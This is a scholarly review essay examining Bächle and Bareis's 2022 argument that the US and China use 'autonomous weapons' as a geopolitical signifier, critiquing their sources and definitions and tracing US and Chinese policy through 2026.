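# Bächle and Bareis on Autonomous Weapons as Geopolitical Signifiers in US and Chinese Policy

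## The article, its concepts and its method

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is most commonly defined as a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *"Autonomous weapons" as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play* (2022), Thomas Christian Bächle and Jascha Bareis argue that the United States and China use the term to display power and national identity, and that each country defines it in a way that leaves its own weapons programmes free of regulation. They also argue that these incompatible definitions make it harder for states to agree on a common rule.

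Bächle and Bareis come from the study of media and political communication, not from engineering or the law of war. The contributors' notes to their co-edited book *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) list Bächle as head of a research programme on digital society at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, and Bareis as a political scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

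Bächle and Bareis each brought earlier work to the article. At HIIG, Bächle had worked with researchers at the University of Bonn on a project about autonomous weapons. It was part of a larger venture on human control of weapons, which the University of Paderborn coordinated and the German research ministry paid for. According to the project's web page, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, one of its main theses is that people who debate these weapons mix existing machines with imagined ones, and that the two then influence each other. HIIG held a conference on the subject in July 2019. Two months later, Bächle and Christoph Ernst, a media scholar at Bonn, wrote a blog post about what they had learned there. *Autonomous weapons* (Ernst and Bächle 2019) already contained the core of the article's argument. In 2018, China had told the United Nations that an autonomous weapon is one that nobody can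 switch off and that evolves by itself. Ernst and Bächle suggested that this extravagant description presumably served to distract from existing weapons that can already act independently.

In a 2021 study called *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. That study and the article on weapons are the first and third papers in Bareis's doctoral dissertation, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (2025). Bareis and Katzenbach found that the four governments told nearly the same story, in which AI is inevitable, it will overturn everything, and rivals are racing ahead, so the state must lead. But the societies the governments promised differed a great deal. Because governments put money behind such promises, the talk helps bring about the promised future. The 2022 article applies this approach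 to military papers, where, as Bareis puts it, the strategy that is only implicit in civilian AI policy becomes very explicit.

### The talks in Geneva

Much of the material comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty under which states restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members took up "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), the diplomats' name for AWS, in 2014. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, which consists of state delegations despite its name, has conducted the talks. Bächle and Bareis use LAWS and AWS almost interchangeably, though they think the word "lethal" mostly evokes images of killer robots.

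The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection stops a proposal, however many states favour it. This makes disputes over wording important. A common definition seems the natural first step towards a binding rule, so a government that doesn't want the rule can spend years debating the definition without appearing obstructive. In 2019 the members adopted eleven voluntary guiding principles. Germany and France had proposed ending the process with a non-binding declaration. When Bächle and Bareis finished the article, delegations were trying to turn the principles into a "normative and operational framework", and they quoted an estimate that unanimous agreement on one was very unlikely.

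### Three ways to define the weapon

Bächle and Bareis sort the existing definitions into three kinds and find fault with all of them.

Some definitions start from the machine's autonomy. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom they quote, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can pick and engage targets independently, based on the information it gathers and the constraints its programmers gave it. An automatic weapon merely reacts to a trigger. But philosophers, psychologists and engineers mean different things by "autonomy". Even among engineers, as Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues pointed out in 2013, it may mean that a machine can take care of itself (self-sufficiency) or that it is free from outside control (self-directedness), and neither guarantees the other. A drone that can find its way and its target unaided, but whose operators let it fire only on command, is self-sufficient and hardly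 self-directed. Both properties also come in degrees, which is why people need words like "semi-autonomous". The term "autonomous" therefore covers a range of machines and does not settle where diplomats should draw the line. In 2018 the German delegation drew it at the ability to learn and develop self-awareness, which no existing weapon has.

Other definitions classify weapons by how much control people keep. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon acts only when a person starts the action. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself, but a person can step in to stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, it needs nobody, although someone is usually still watching. Bächle and Bareis repeat Crootof's objection that this scheme classifies ways of using a weapon more than the weapon itself. The same gun may fire by itself at one time and wait for permission at another, without any change in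 its capacities. It is also not always possible to tell which part of a joint action came from the operator and which from the software. The phrase "meaningful human control", which many delegations favour, does not help much either, and they quote the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's remark that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

Bächle and Bareis give Crootof's objection too much weight. A treaty can regulate how a machine is used, even if human supervision reveals little about what the machine *is*. In the sentence they cite, Crootof herself classes supervision as a matter of "usage—and thus regulation".

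The most common definitions today are based on function. For the US Department of Defense, an autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise defines such weapons by autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. This approach seems more practical, since one can check whether a given weapon does these two things. Bächle and Bareis, again following Ekelhof, object that both verbs are ambiguous. Selecting a target may mean telling a soldier from a civilian, or it may mean the planning process that put the target on a list. It is also unclear what counts as a single attack, and when it starts and ends. They add that the functional definition fails to separate new weapons from old ones, because automatic guns that defend ships against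 missiles have met it for decades.

The last complaint is different, because a definition that covers old weapons along with new ones is broad, and a broad definition can be perfectly clear. Bächle and Bareis tend to confuse breadth with vagueness. Their three kinds of definition also overlap. They introduce the Pentagon's wording as the model of a functional definition, then criticise it in their analysis of American policy for resting on whether a human operator is present. The wording fits both descriptions, and they partly concede the overlap when they say that functional definitions rearrange and combine the other two kinds.

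Bächle and Bareis conclude that no definition will settle what counts as an autonomous weapon, because a weapon's autonomy depends on the military setting and each government interprets the words in its own interest. They therefore examine how states use the term instead of trying to define it.

### Imaginary and signifier

Bächle and Bareis borrow the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries from science and technology studies, the field that examines how technology and society shape each other. Sheila Jasanoff defines these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". In her definition, the visions draw on shared understandings of social life and social order, which people believe science and technology can bring about and which in turn support scientific and technical advance. The concept also includes fears, such as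 the fear of failing to innovate. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim used it in 2009 to compare nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Bächle and Bareis apply it, schematically by their own account, to an America that wants to be exceptional and lead the world and a China that promises a harmonious and stable society, with both counting on AI to achieve these goals.

Bächle and Bareis never define *signifier* and cite no theorist of signs for it. In the linguistic tradition of Ferdinand de Saussure, the signifier is the form of a sign, the sound or the written word, and the signified is the idea that goes with it. An "empty" signifier, a term political theorists associate chiefly with Ernesto Laclau, is a word with so little fixed content that people can use it to express very different hopes and demands. Bächle and Bareis call autonomous weapons systems "an empty and hence flexible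 signifier", so this sense fits. Because nobody can say exactly what the weapon is, a government can make it stand for national pride or for a threat. A *geopolitical* signifier, then, is a word or a technology whose open meaning lets a state signal power, identity or menace to its rivals.

The concepts of the sociotechnical imaginary and the signifier do not fit together easily. Jasanoff defines an imaginary as something people hold in common, mostly without having chosen it. Yet Bächle and Bareis write of AI imaginations that states deliberately promote, and they say in their conclusion that states deploy sociotechnical imaginaries strategically. They use *signifier* in both ways too. In one sentence a country's talk about autonomous weapons reveals what it projects onto technology, and in the next it is an instrument of power, with deterrence as an example. This affects how one reads a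 document, because a phrase in a Pentagon paper may reveal something its writer did not intend, or somebody may have chosen it for its effect.

An official may sincerely believe in America's technological destiny and still choose the sentence that will worry Beijing. Bächle and Bareis come close to this position when they say that the larger imaginaries motivate and legitimate a government's freedom in defining the weapon. The imaginary would then be a shared belief, and the particular definition would be what the state uses strategically. This claim needs evidence that the vision is widely shared outside government and that officials chose their wording on purpose. A ministry's published papers are poor evidence of either. Opinion polls, newspapers and films would be better evidence of the first, and drafts or interviews of the second.

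Bareis returned to the problem in his dissertation, where one of his research questions is how far sociotechnical imaginaries, besides mirroring a culture, can also serve as "strategic national weapons of confusion and deterrence". He finds that "imaginary", "vision" and "forecast" describe such conduct inadequately and proposes the word *hype*, by which he means bold promises by people who want attention and followers and care little whether the promises are plausible. He also acknowledges that public ideas about AI come partly from intentional framing and partly from larger cultural narratives that nobody intends. In the 2025 book, Bächle and Bareis describe the same mixture as the "realities" of autonomous weapons, which they consider connected with sociotechnical imaginaries but not identical to them. Both seem to have come to find the concept of imaginaries too narrow for how they used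 it in 2022.

### The documents and how the authors read them

Bächle and Bareis base their analysis on 38 documents, which they list in a table. Twenty-five are American, with nine papers for the CCW and sixteen other government documents. Thirteen are Chinese, with three from the CCW and ten from elsewhere. They range from a Chinese defence white paper of March 2011 to an American report for Congress of April 2022. Bächle and Bareis say they included all relevant CCW papers from the two countries since the talks began, and government documents from 2011 onwards on AWS "or synonymously" on military AI. They say they chose 2011 because the Pentagon issued the first comprehensive directive on autonomy in weapons that year, but their own table correctly dates the directive to November 2012. A *Correction* published in December 2022 extended the dates in the table's caption to 2022 and tidied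 up headings and cross-references, but it did not fix the error about the directive or change the argument.

The article uses military AI and autonomous weapons "synonymously", so it counts the Pentagon's data strategy as a document about weapons. But armed forces also use AI for maintenance, logistics and sorting images, and most of these systems never fire at anything. Some of the American documents have even less to do with weapons, such as a federal plan for automated vehicles, a summary of a White House meeting on AI in industry, and the AI strategy of the Department of Homeland Security. The Chinese list includes a white paper on technical standards. Papers like these may show how a government talks about technology in general, but they are weak evidence of how it talks about weapons, and they make the collection look bigger than the part of it that bears on the thesis. The documents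 also differ in authority. They include a Pentagon directive, which binds the armed forces, but also a speech and papers by the Congressional Research Service, whose staff describe policy for members of Congress and do not set it.

The documents are also unevenly spread over time. The last Chinese government document dates from September 2019, and the only later Chinese item is a comment to the CCW from May 2021. Ten of the American documents are later than September 2019, so a reader can follow shifts in American wording into 2022 but has almost no material for doing the same with China after 2019.

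Bareis calls the approach of all the papers in the dissertation hermeneutical, meaning that the researcher interprets a text as part of the disputes and confusions in which people wrote it. In the article, Bächle and Bareis distinguish several layers in a position paper. On the surface it contains technical definitions, but it also reassures a nation about its standing in the world and can serve that nation's interests, whether by identifying threats or by leaving a definition conveniently open. They describe no coding procedure. They give no list of categories or rule for choosing which passages to quote, and they don't say what happened when they read a passage differently. This is common in close reading, and a coding scheme would not by itself reveal what a ministry intended. But without one, readers can't tell how many of the 38 documents support the interpretation, how many have no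 bearing on it and whether any count against it. The lack of any record of contrary passages is more regrettable because Bächle had put forward the central reading of the Chinese definition three years earlier.

In the published article, Bächle and Bareis state only that they both contributed to all parts. In his dissertation, Bareis claims the major part of the empirical research and of the analysis of military doctrines, a minor part in everything else, and about half of the work overall. This implies that the conceptual sections are mostly Bächle's work.

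The article's most serious limit is that neither author speaks Chinese, as they say in a footnote, so they used only official documents for which they had a suitable translation. They think this does no harm because such documents are meant for allies and adversaries, and they are interested in the signals sent to those readers. This is a fair defence of their analysis of signals, but not of their analysis of the imaginary, which Chinese people would have to hold in common and which one would look for in what Chinese officials write for Chinese readers.

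Bächle has since partly remedied this. For a chapter of the 2025 volume, he and Xiran Liu, a student of communication science in Zurich, collected around fifty articles on military AI that Chinese state media published between 2017 and 2024. They worked from the Chinese text and gave their search terms. The 2022 article had mentioned only in a footnote that Mandarin has no direct equivalent of "autonomous". Bächle and Liu describe an ambiguity that a translation can hide. The word *zizhu* (自主) can also mean independent or self-reliant, and when Chinese state media put it next to the word for weapon, they are usually praising the country for developing its arms without foreign help. "Autonomously developing weapons" and "developing autonomous weapons" consist of the same Chinese words in a different order. A search for the two words together would therefore find a lot of praise for national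 industry and very little about machines that choose their own targets.

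## What the article says about the United States

Bächle and Bareis read the American documents as those of a leading power that feels threatened and believes it can keep its place only through better technology. They first cite a speech on the "Third Offset Strategy" that Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave in January 2015. In Pentagon usage, an offset is a technical lead that makes up for an opponent's larger forces. Nuclear weapons were the first and precision-guided weapons the second. Work wanted a third, based largely on robotics and autonomy. He feared that America's "technological overmatch" was eroding, which would make rivals harder to deter, and said "we simply cannot allow that to happen."

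Pentagon officials made similar claims in later documents. The AI strategy of February 2019 predicted that "smart software" inside autonomous machines would take over tasks that normally need human intelligence. The digital modernization strategy of July 2019 called innovation essential to "preserving and expanding" the country's military advantage. The data strategy of September 2020 predicted that better data management would bring advantages "over competitors and adversaries alike". Bächle and Bareis conclude that autonomous systems serve as a "promise of salvation" that will secure America's geopolitical needs.

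The quotations show that the Pentagon is preoccupied with its lead, but they show much less about autonomous weapons. The modernization strategy is a plan for the department's information technology, and its sentence about innovation could apply to a new computer network as well as to a new missile. One passage directly discusses how machine learning could help unmanned machines navigate, avoid obstacles and move in swarms, but Bächle and Bareis give no source for it. A defence ministry also needs money from the legislature, which gives it an ordinary reason to describe its lead as shrinking.

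In a paper for the CCW talks in March 2018, the American delegation made a gentler, humanitarian case for autonomous functions. It argued that they could save lives because commanders would know better where civilians are, weapons would hit military objectives more accurately, and troops could stay farther from the enemy. Bächle and Bareis object that this equates military progress with humanitarian progress. They call the claims highly debatable but don't examine them, and a government may sincerely believe such an argument while also benefiting from it.

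### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The article's other main claim is that the American definition leaves the country's weapons programmes unconstrained. The claim rests on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets, and expressly includes weapons that a human operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. When Bächle and Bareis analyse the definition of an autonomous weapon, they garble it by starting the quotation mid-sentence, after the words "select and engage", although they quote it correctly earlier in the article.

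The slip is unfortunate, because Bächle and Bareis go on to argue that the definition reduces autonomy to automation. They write that any system that carries out a task by itself once switched on would meet the criterion, however rudimentary. But a weapon must select and engage targets to meet it, and most automatic machines do neither. Mines are about the crudest devices that might otherwise qualify, and the directive exempts them, along with unguided munitions and other things, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019) explains.

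Bächle and Bareis are right that the definition doesn't distinguish between a simple program and one that learns, but they don't mention that the directive covers learning elsewhere. According to the same primer, a weapon must be tested and evaluated again if machine learning changes how it operates.

A broad definition may also restrain the Pentagon more than a narrow one. Under the 2012 rules, three senior officials had to approve fully autonomous weapons, and certain supervised and semi-autonomous ones, before formal development and again before fielding. An official who wanted a programme to avoid this review would prefer a narrow definition of "autonomous" and a broad one of "semi-autonomous". The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012 that the directive's stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". This suggests that the directive's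 drafters were thinking about accidents at least as much as about rivals or diplomats.

Bächle and Bareis's main example is the Phalanx, a gun that has defended American ships against missiles and aircraft since the 1980s. From a single mounting, it searches for a threat, evaluates and tracks it, fires, checks whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire. It clearly meets the directive's definition, yet it caused little regulatory concern when it was new. Bächle and Bareis worry that such a wide category hides important advances.

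The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which Bächle and Bareis discuss only in a footnote, supports their thesis better than the Phalanx does. By their figure, this stealthy missile can travel around 500 nautical miles before it strikes. They count it among the "fire-and-forget" weapons, which the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target. Several experts they cite would call it autonomous. The directive's wording allows both views. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, but semi-autonomous if its makers *intend* it to engage only what a person has selected, so a missile that can choose but isn't meant to fits both descriptions. A person may also select a group of targets, such as the ships in a formation, and leave the missile to pick one. A government could therefore keep a sophisticated weapon out of the stricter category by describing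 it in the right way, so the definition may cover too little here. In the case of the Phalanx it covers too much, which doesn't help a new weapon avoid the stricter category.

### Whether the United States already has them

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) states that the United States "does not currently have LAWS in its inventory". Bächle and Bareis say this is "strictly speaking, false" by the Pentagon's own definition. They argue that because the Pentagon's directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon and the United States has had LAWS for decades.

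But the Congressional Research Service (CRS) reserves "LAWS" for weapons with the human out of the loop and puts supervised weapons in a separate category. Crews supervise the Phalanx, so by this usage it doesn't count and the denial may well be true. The word "lethal" raises another difficulty, because the Phalanx shoots at missiles and aircraft. According to the CRS's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), most delegations in Geneva took the word to mean that a weapon is for use against people and not equipment.

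The CRS is partly to blame, because it attributes its narrower category to the directive, whose definition of autonomous weapons includes supervised ones. Bächle and Bareis are therefore right that the classifications are inconsistent, since the same gun is autonomous under Pentagon policy but doesn't count as a LAWS in the CRS's paper for Congress. But the inconsistency arose between two institutions, and nothing suggests that anyone planned it.

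Bächle and Bareis's account of the past has better support than they knew. In its April 2021 paper *International Discussions*, the CRS cited a report by the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which found that the United States developed LAWS in the 1980s but no longer has any. The board can't have meant the Phalanx, because it is still in service.

### The claim that American language hardened

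Bächle and Bareis also argue that American rhetoric grew harsher up to 2022, but nearly all their evidence comes from Congressional Research Service (CRS) papers. They call these "Congress papers" or position papers, and they attribute an analyst's words to Congress with the phrase "the US Congress made clear". The CRS doesn't speak for Congress as a body, let alone for the Pentagon or the delegation in Geneva.

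Bächle and Bareis's most serious charge is that the United States lowered its standard of human control in 2022. They quote a CRS paper from April of that year, according to which the human judgment the directive calls for "does not require manual human 'control'" of a weapon, only broader human involvement in decisions about its use. They interpret this as a reaction to a worsening geopolitical situation. But nearly the same sentence already appeared in the March 2019 primer and in the December 2020 primer, which Bächle and Bareis list among their sources and quote for other purposes.

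In both primers, the sentence follows a quotation from an August 2018 American paper for the CCW, also on their list, in which officials call "appropriate" a "flexible term". They were explaining the directive's requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The standard was already loose by 2018 and did not become looser in 2022. This refutes the claim that the standard was weakened, but supports the article's more general point that American officials like wording they can stretch. The officials said openly that the term was flexible, which makes it unlikely that they were trying to confuse anyone.

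Bächle and Bareis quote a CRS paper of December 2021 in which "some analysts" accuse China of maintaining "strategic ambiguity" about LAWS, and they call this the first time the United States openly treated the negotiations as a power play. But the CRS had already included the remark in April 2021 and in August 2019. The 2019 version was sharper than the 2021 wording, saying that some believed China was being ambiguous in order "to pursue its military goals".

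Their last example does show a change in wording. In 2020 the Congressional Research Service (CRS) wrote that the United States might have to develop LAWS if "potential U.S. adversaries" did so. By its *Defense Primer* of November 2021, the phrase had become "U.S. competitors". Bächle and Bareis see this as a "carefully orchestrated strategic tightening of rhetoric". But "competitor" is usually the milder word, and the Pentagon's data strategy, which they quote, names competitors and adversaries separately. One could answer that the new phrase covers more countries and so makes American development easier to justify. Either way, the CRS made the change, and Bächle and Bareis offer no evidence that anyone in the executive branch asked for it.

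Without these examples, there is little evidence that the US position hardened. The humanitarian argument didn't fade either, although Bächle and Bareis suggest it did. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (March 2026) still cites the 2018 paper as the government's answer to ethical objections. The remaining evidence supports a more static picture, in which the government wants military superiority, opposes a ban and keeps its central standard flexible.

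### American policy since 2022

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. In the Department of Defense's own account, an official called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, who then ran the responsible policy office, told Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon. The new version specifies more clearly which weapons need senior review, sets up a working group to support the reviews and requires AI in weapons to conform to the department's ethical principles. The new testing rules also require a weapon to complete its engagements within a set geographic area and time. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association later told Breaking Defense that he thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". The revision fits the article's thesis in that it rules out no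 weapon. But it also made the published procedure clearer, which fits less well because ambiguity would have called for a vaguer one.

Officials have become less forthcoming about what goes through that procedure. In 2019 and 2020 the Congressional Research Service (CRS) stated that the United States wasn't developing LAWS and that no weapon had undergone the senior review. DefenseScoop (2023) reported in October that the Pentagon would not say whether any had. The CRS then changed its wording. Its *Defense Primer* (2025) says the country "is not known to currently have LAWS", and by March 2026 the CRS was writing that senior officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether the country is developing them or has already done so. The CRS also used to ask whether the United States should "initiate or accelerate" its own development of LAWS, but in 2026 it asks whether to "slow or accelerate"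 it.

It would be a mistake to treat these edits as government signals, the way Bächle and Bareis treated the earlier ones. But DefenseScoop's account of unanswered questions is independent evidence that officials are keeping quiet. It is the best evidence that the United States is being strategically ambiguous, and it appeared only after the article. However, the ambiguity is about what the United States has, not how it defines the weapon. Armed forces also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to signaling.

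In November 2023 the State Department issued a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. Bächle and Bareis had predicted something similar in 2022, when they noted that Washington was promoting a non-binding code of conduct and called such initiatives a "fig leaf" for governments that want to avoid strict rules. The declaration fits that description insofar as it is non-binding, though voluntary commitments can still affect how armed forces train and buy weapons.

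Congress has been asking for more information. The defence act for 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of LAWS until the end of 2029, and the act for 2026 requires notice whenever the Pentagon waives the directive's review. The article treats "the USA" as a single speaker, but here one branch of government is trying to find out what another is doing. These requirements don't remove ambiguity for other countries, since what the committees learn need not become public.

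In 2026 the argument moved to the companies that supply the software. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

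The Pentagon wanted to keep its options open, as Bächle and Bareis say it does. But a supplier might interpret a vague definition strictly, so instead of relying on vagueness, the Pentagon demanded a clause that made the definition irrelevant. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed a "critical gap", because nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The lack of an agreed definition still causes problems for contracts that forbid "fully autonomous weapons", as it does for treaties.

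President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) interpreted it as a response to the dispute. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Its language is close to Work's in 2015. It calls for AI to preserve America's "technical overmatch against our adversaries and strategic competitors", and describes those competitors as using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Of all the American documents since 2022, this one best fits the doctrinal reading because it combines a leading power, threatening rivals and confidence in technology.

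The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it would balance rapid adoption against the danger that adversaries might manipulate autonomous weapons into hitting civilians or friendly troops. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 directive is still the latest publicly known version, so it is unclear whether the definitions will change.

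In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to Liang. Among other things, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and that the system record how it selected targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include such rules in the final bill. The senators' approach is a counterexample to the idea that a state must keep its terms loose to build these weapons, since they want both more autonomy and a tighter standard.

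Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and by 2 December its planners had an internal memo with near-term deadlines, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is meant to combine and improve the military's drone operations, according to her earlier article, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). People fly many military drones by remote control, and the directive doesn't count those as autonomous weapons. Here "autonomous" works much as Bächle and Bareis say it does, advertising power and covering far more than the Pentagon's own definition.

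## What the article says about China

Bächle and Bareis find Chinese military doctrine "more complex and ambivalent" than American doctrine. They say China used to present itself as an underdog that avoided a direct contest with the United States, but has since become an assertive power that wants to lead the world in AI, though it still denies wanting to dominate other countries.

Bächle and Bareis begin with the "Three Warfares", a guideline that the Chinese Communist Party and its army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), announced in 2003. Its aim is to frame a dispute so favourably to China that opponents see military action as irrational. Psychological warfare deters, shocks or demoralises opponents so that they make bad decisions. Media warfare influences public opinion at home and abroad to win support for Chinese military action. Legal warfare, or "lawfare", exploits gaps and vague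 terms in international law to widen China's freedom of action and narrow its opponents'. Lawfare matters most to the article because they later use it to explain how China defines autonomous weapons.

For their account of the Three Warfares, Bächle and Bareis rely on English-language studies, including one written for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and cite none of the thirteen Chinese documents in their collection. These studies may well be accurate, but an analyst who works for a rival's defence ministry has some reason to expect cunning. Lawfare is also such a broad idea that almost any conduct fits it. China may propose a treaty to restrict its rivals or resist one to avoid being restricted itself. American officials like flexible terms too, and their preference can be explained without a special doctrine.

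The image of the underdog comes partly from the idea of *shashoujian* (杀手锏), which Bächle and Bareis translate as "trump card". China would concentrate on the weapons that, in Jiang Zemin's words, "the enemy is most fearful of", instead of competing with the United States in every field. Jiang chaired the Central Military Commission until the mid-2000s, so his remark is at least a decade older than the papers that illustrate China's new confidence.

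Bächle and Bareis begin their account of that new confidence in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the professional Lee Sedol at the board game Go. They report that 280 million people in China watched live. Some authors call the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into spending more on science. Bächle and Bareis claim only that the match "may well have contributed" to the rise in Chinese technology spending. In July 2017 the government published a national AI plan, in which it wrote of grasping the "strategic initiative" and building a "first-mover advantage".

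The July 2019 defence white paper is more mixed. In it, the government insists on reunification with Taiwan and on its maritime claims, and blames the United States for harming "global strategic stability". But the government also promises never to seek "Hegemony, Expansion or Spheres of Influence".

China's change from underdog to assertive power is less certain than it looks. The evidence for the underdog comes mostly from analysts' accounts of military thinking, while the evidence for the assertive power comes from papers the government published for an international audience. Both views could exist at the same time, since a country's officers may see it as weaker than its diplomats portray it. Chinese leaders have also disclaimed hegemony since the 1970s, so the white paper's disclaimer is not new. Bächle and Bareis nevertheless call today's China an "assertive hegemon", without arguing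 that the disclaimer is insincere. None of the official statements they quote at this stage mentions autonomous weapons, and they turn to the CCW for statements that do.

### The five characteristics

On 11 April 2018 the Chinese delegation submitted a position paper to the talks in Geneva. It wrote that LAWS "should include but not be limited to" five characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
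- **Autonomy:** nobody intervenes or exercises control at any point while the weapon carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
- **Indiscriminate effect:** the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** the weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

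Bächle and Bareis misquote the passage on indiscriminate effect, writing that the device is "killing and aiming". Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quoted it as "killing and maiming" within a week of the Chinese paper's date, and China used the same phrase again in 2022. The error is evidently a dropped letter and doesn't affect their argument.

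If a weapon must have all five characteristics, hardly anything qualifies. A simple landmine comes close, since it kills indiscriminately, needs no operator and can't be switched off remotely, but it doesn't learn. A drone that learns in flight and picks its own targets falls outside the category if its operators can call it back or if it can tell a tank from a bus. As Kania pointed out, even a failsafe for shutting the weapon down would exempt it. The words "not be limited to" don't widen the category, because any further characteristic would be one more condition to meet. Few commanders would want a weapon that did qualify, since it might attack their own troops and they couldn't stop it.

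For Bächle and Bareis, "the real crux" is the impossibility of termination, which they call "nothing but absurd". They argue that machines depend on infrastructure and supervision and aren't perpetual motion machines. But the delegation described a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, not one that runs for ever, and every bullet and many missiles fit that description. The definition becomes strange only when it requires the same weapon to learn and kill indiscriminately as well.

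Bächle and Bareis also dismiss the lethality criterion as "stating the obvious", although it excludes many systems, such as surveillance drones and jammers, that can be highly autonomous without killing anyone. The Chinese delegation's idea of autonomy is narrower than the American one too, because a weapon would not count as autonomous if a person took part at any stage of the task.

Bächle and Bareis are wrong to write that the criterion of indiscriminate effect shows "compliance to the Geneva Principles" of the law of war. Those principles require an attacker to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and a weapon that kills regardless of its target violates them. Perhaps Bächle and Bareis mean that China honours the principles by condemning such a weapon, but even then they miss a better argument for their thesis. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so a new ban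 on only these would prohibit almost nothing that states may lawfully do today.

### What China proposed, and when

Bächle and Bareis write that China favoured preventive arms control in 2017 and became more critical of it in 2018. Their evidence for the earlier position is a speech by the head of the Chinese delegation at the Fifth Review Conference, a meeting CCW members hold every five years to review the convention. But according to the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the conference met from 12 to 16 December 2016, and Kania, whose essay they cite, gives the correct year. The supposed change therefore took sixteen months, not the four their dating implies.

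Bächle and Bareis don't list a position paper that China also submitted to the 2016 conference, and this omission matters more than the date. In China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), the delegation supported "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS" and named the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model. That protocol bans the use and transfer of such lasers but not their development.

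To illustrate the more critical attitude, Bächle and Bareis quote the April 2018 paper, in which the Chinese delegation rejected any "prejudged outcome" that might impede the development of AI. Kania also noticed that the delegation had left out its earlier support for a binding protocol. But two days after the paper's date, the delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the delegation told campaigners that it meant only use, not development or production. Human Rights Watch found this "unsurprising", because China is among the countries most advanced in pursuing such weapons.

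So China wanted a binding rule on the use of LAWS in both 2016 and 2018, and didn't turn against one in between. It offered no limit on development either time. But its description of the weapons changed. In 2016 China treated LAWS as closely related to existing weapons, with a practical use in places where nuclear, biological or chemical weapons pose a threat. It also warned that they would make war cheaper and more frequent, and that they couldn't reliably distinguish between soldiers and civilians. It treated that inability as a reason to regulate them. In 2018 the delegation made it part of the definition, so a weapon that can distinguish is no longer a LAWS and falls outside the ban. This change supports Bächle and Bareis's suspicion much better than the change they describe.

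China's 2016 paper also complicates Bächle and Bareis's claim that China cultivates vague language. In it, China complained that "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" were vague and asked for a strict definition of the human role. Most of China's own 2018 definition is clear enough, though extremely narrow. The part about evolution is unclear, because nobody can say in advance which human's expectations a machine would have to exceed.

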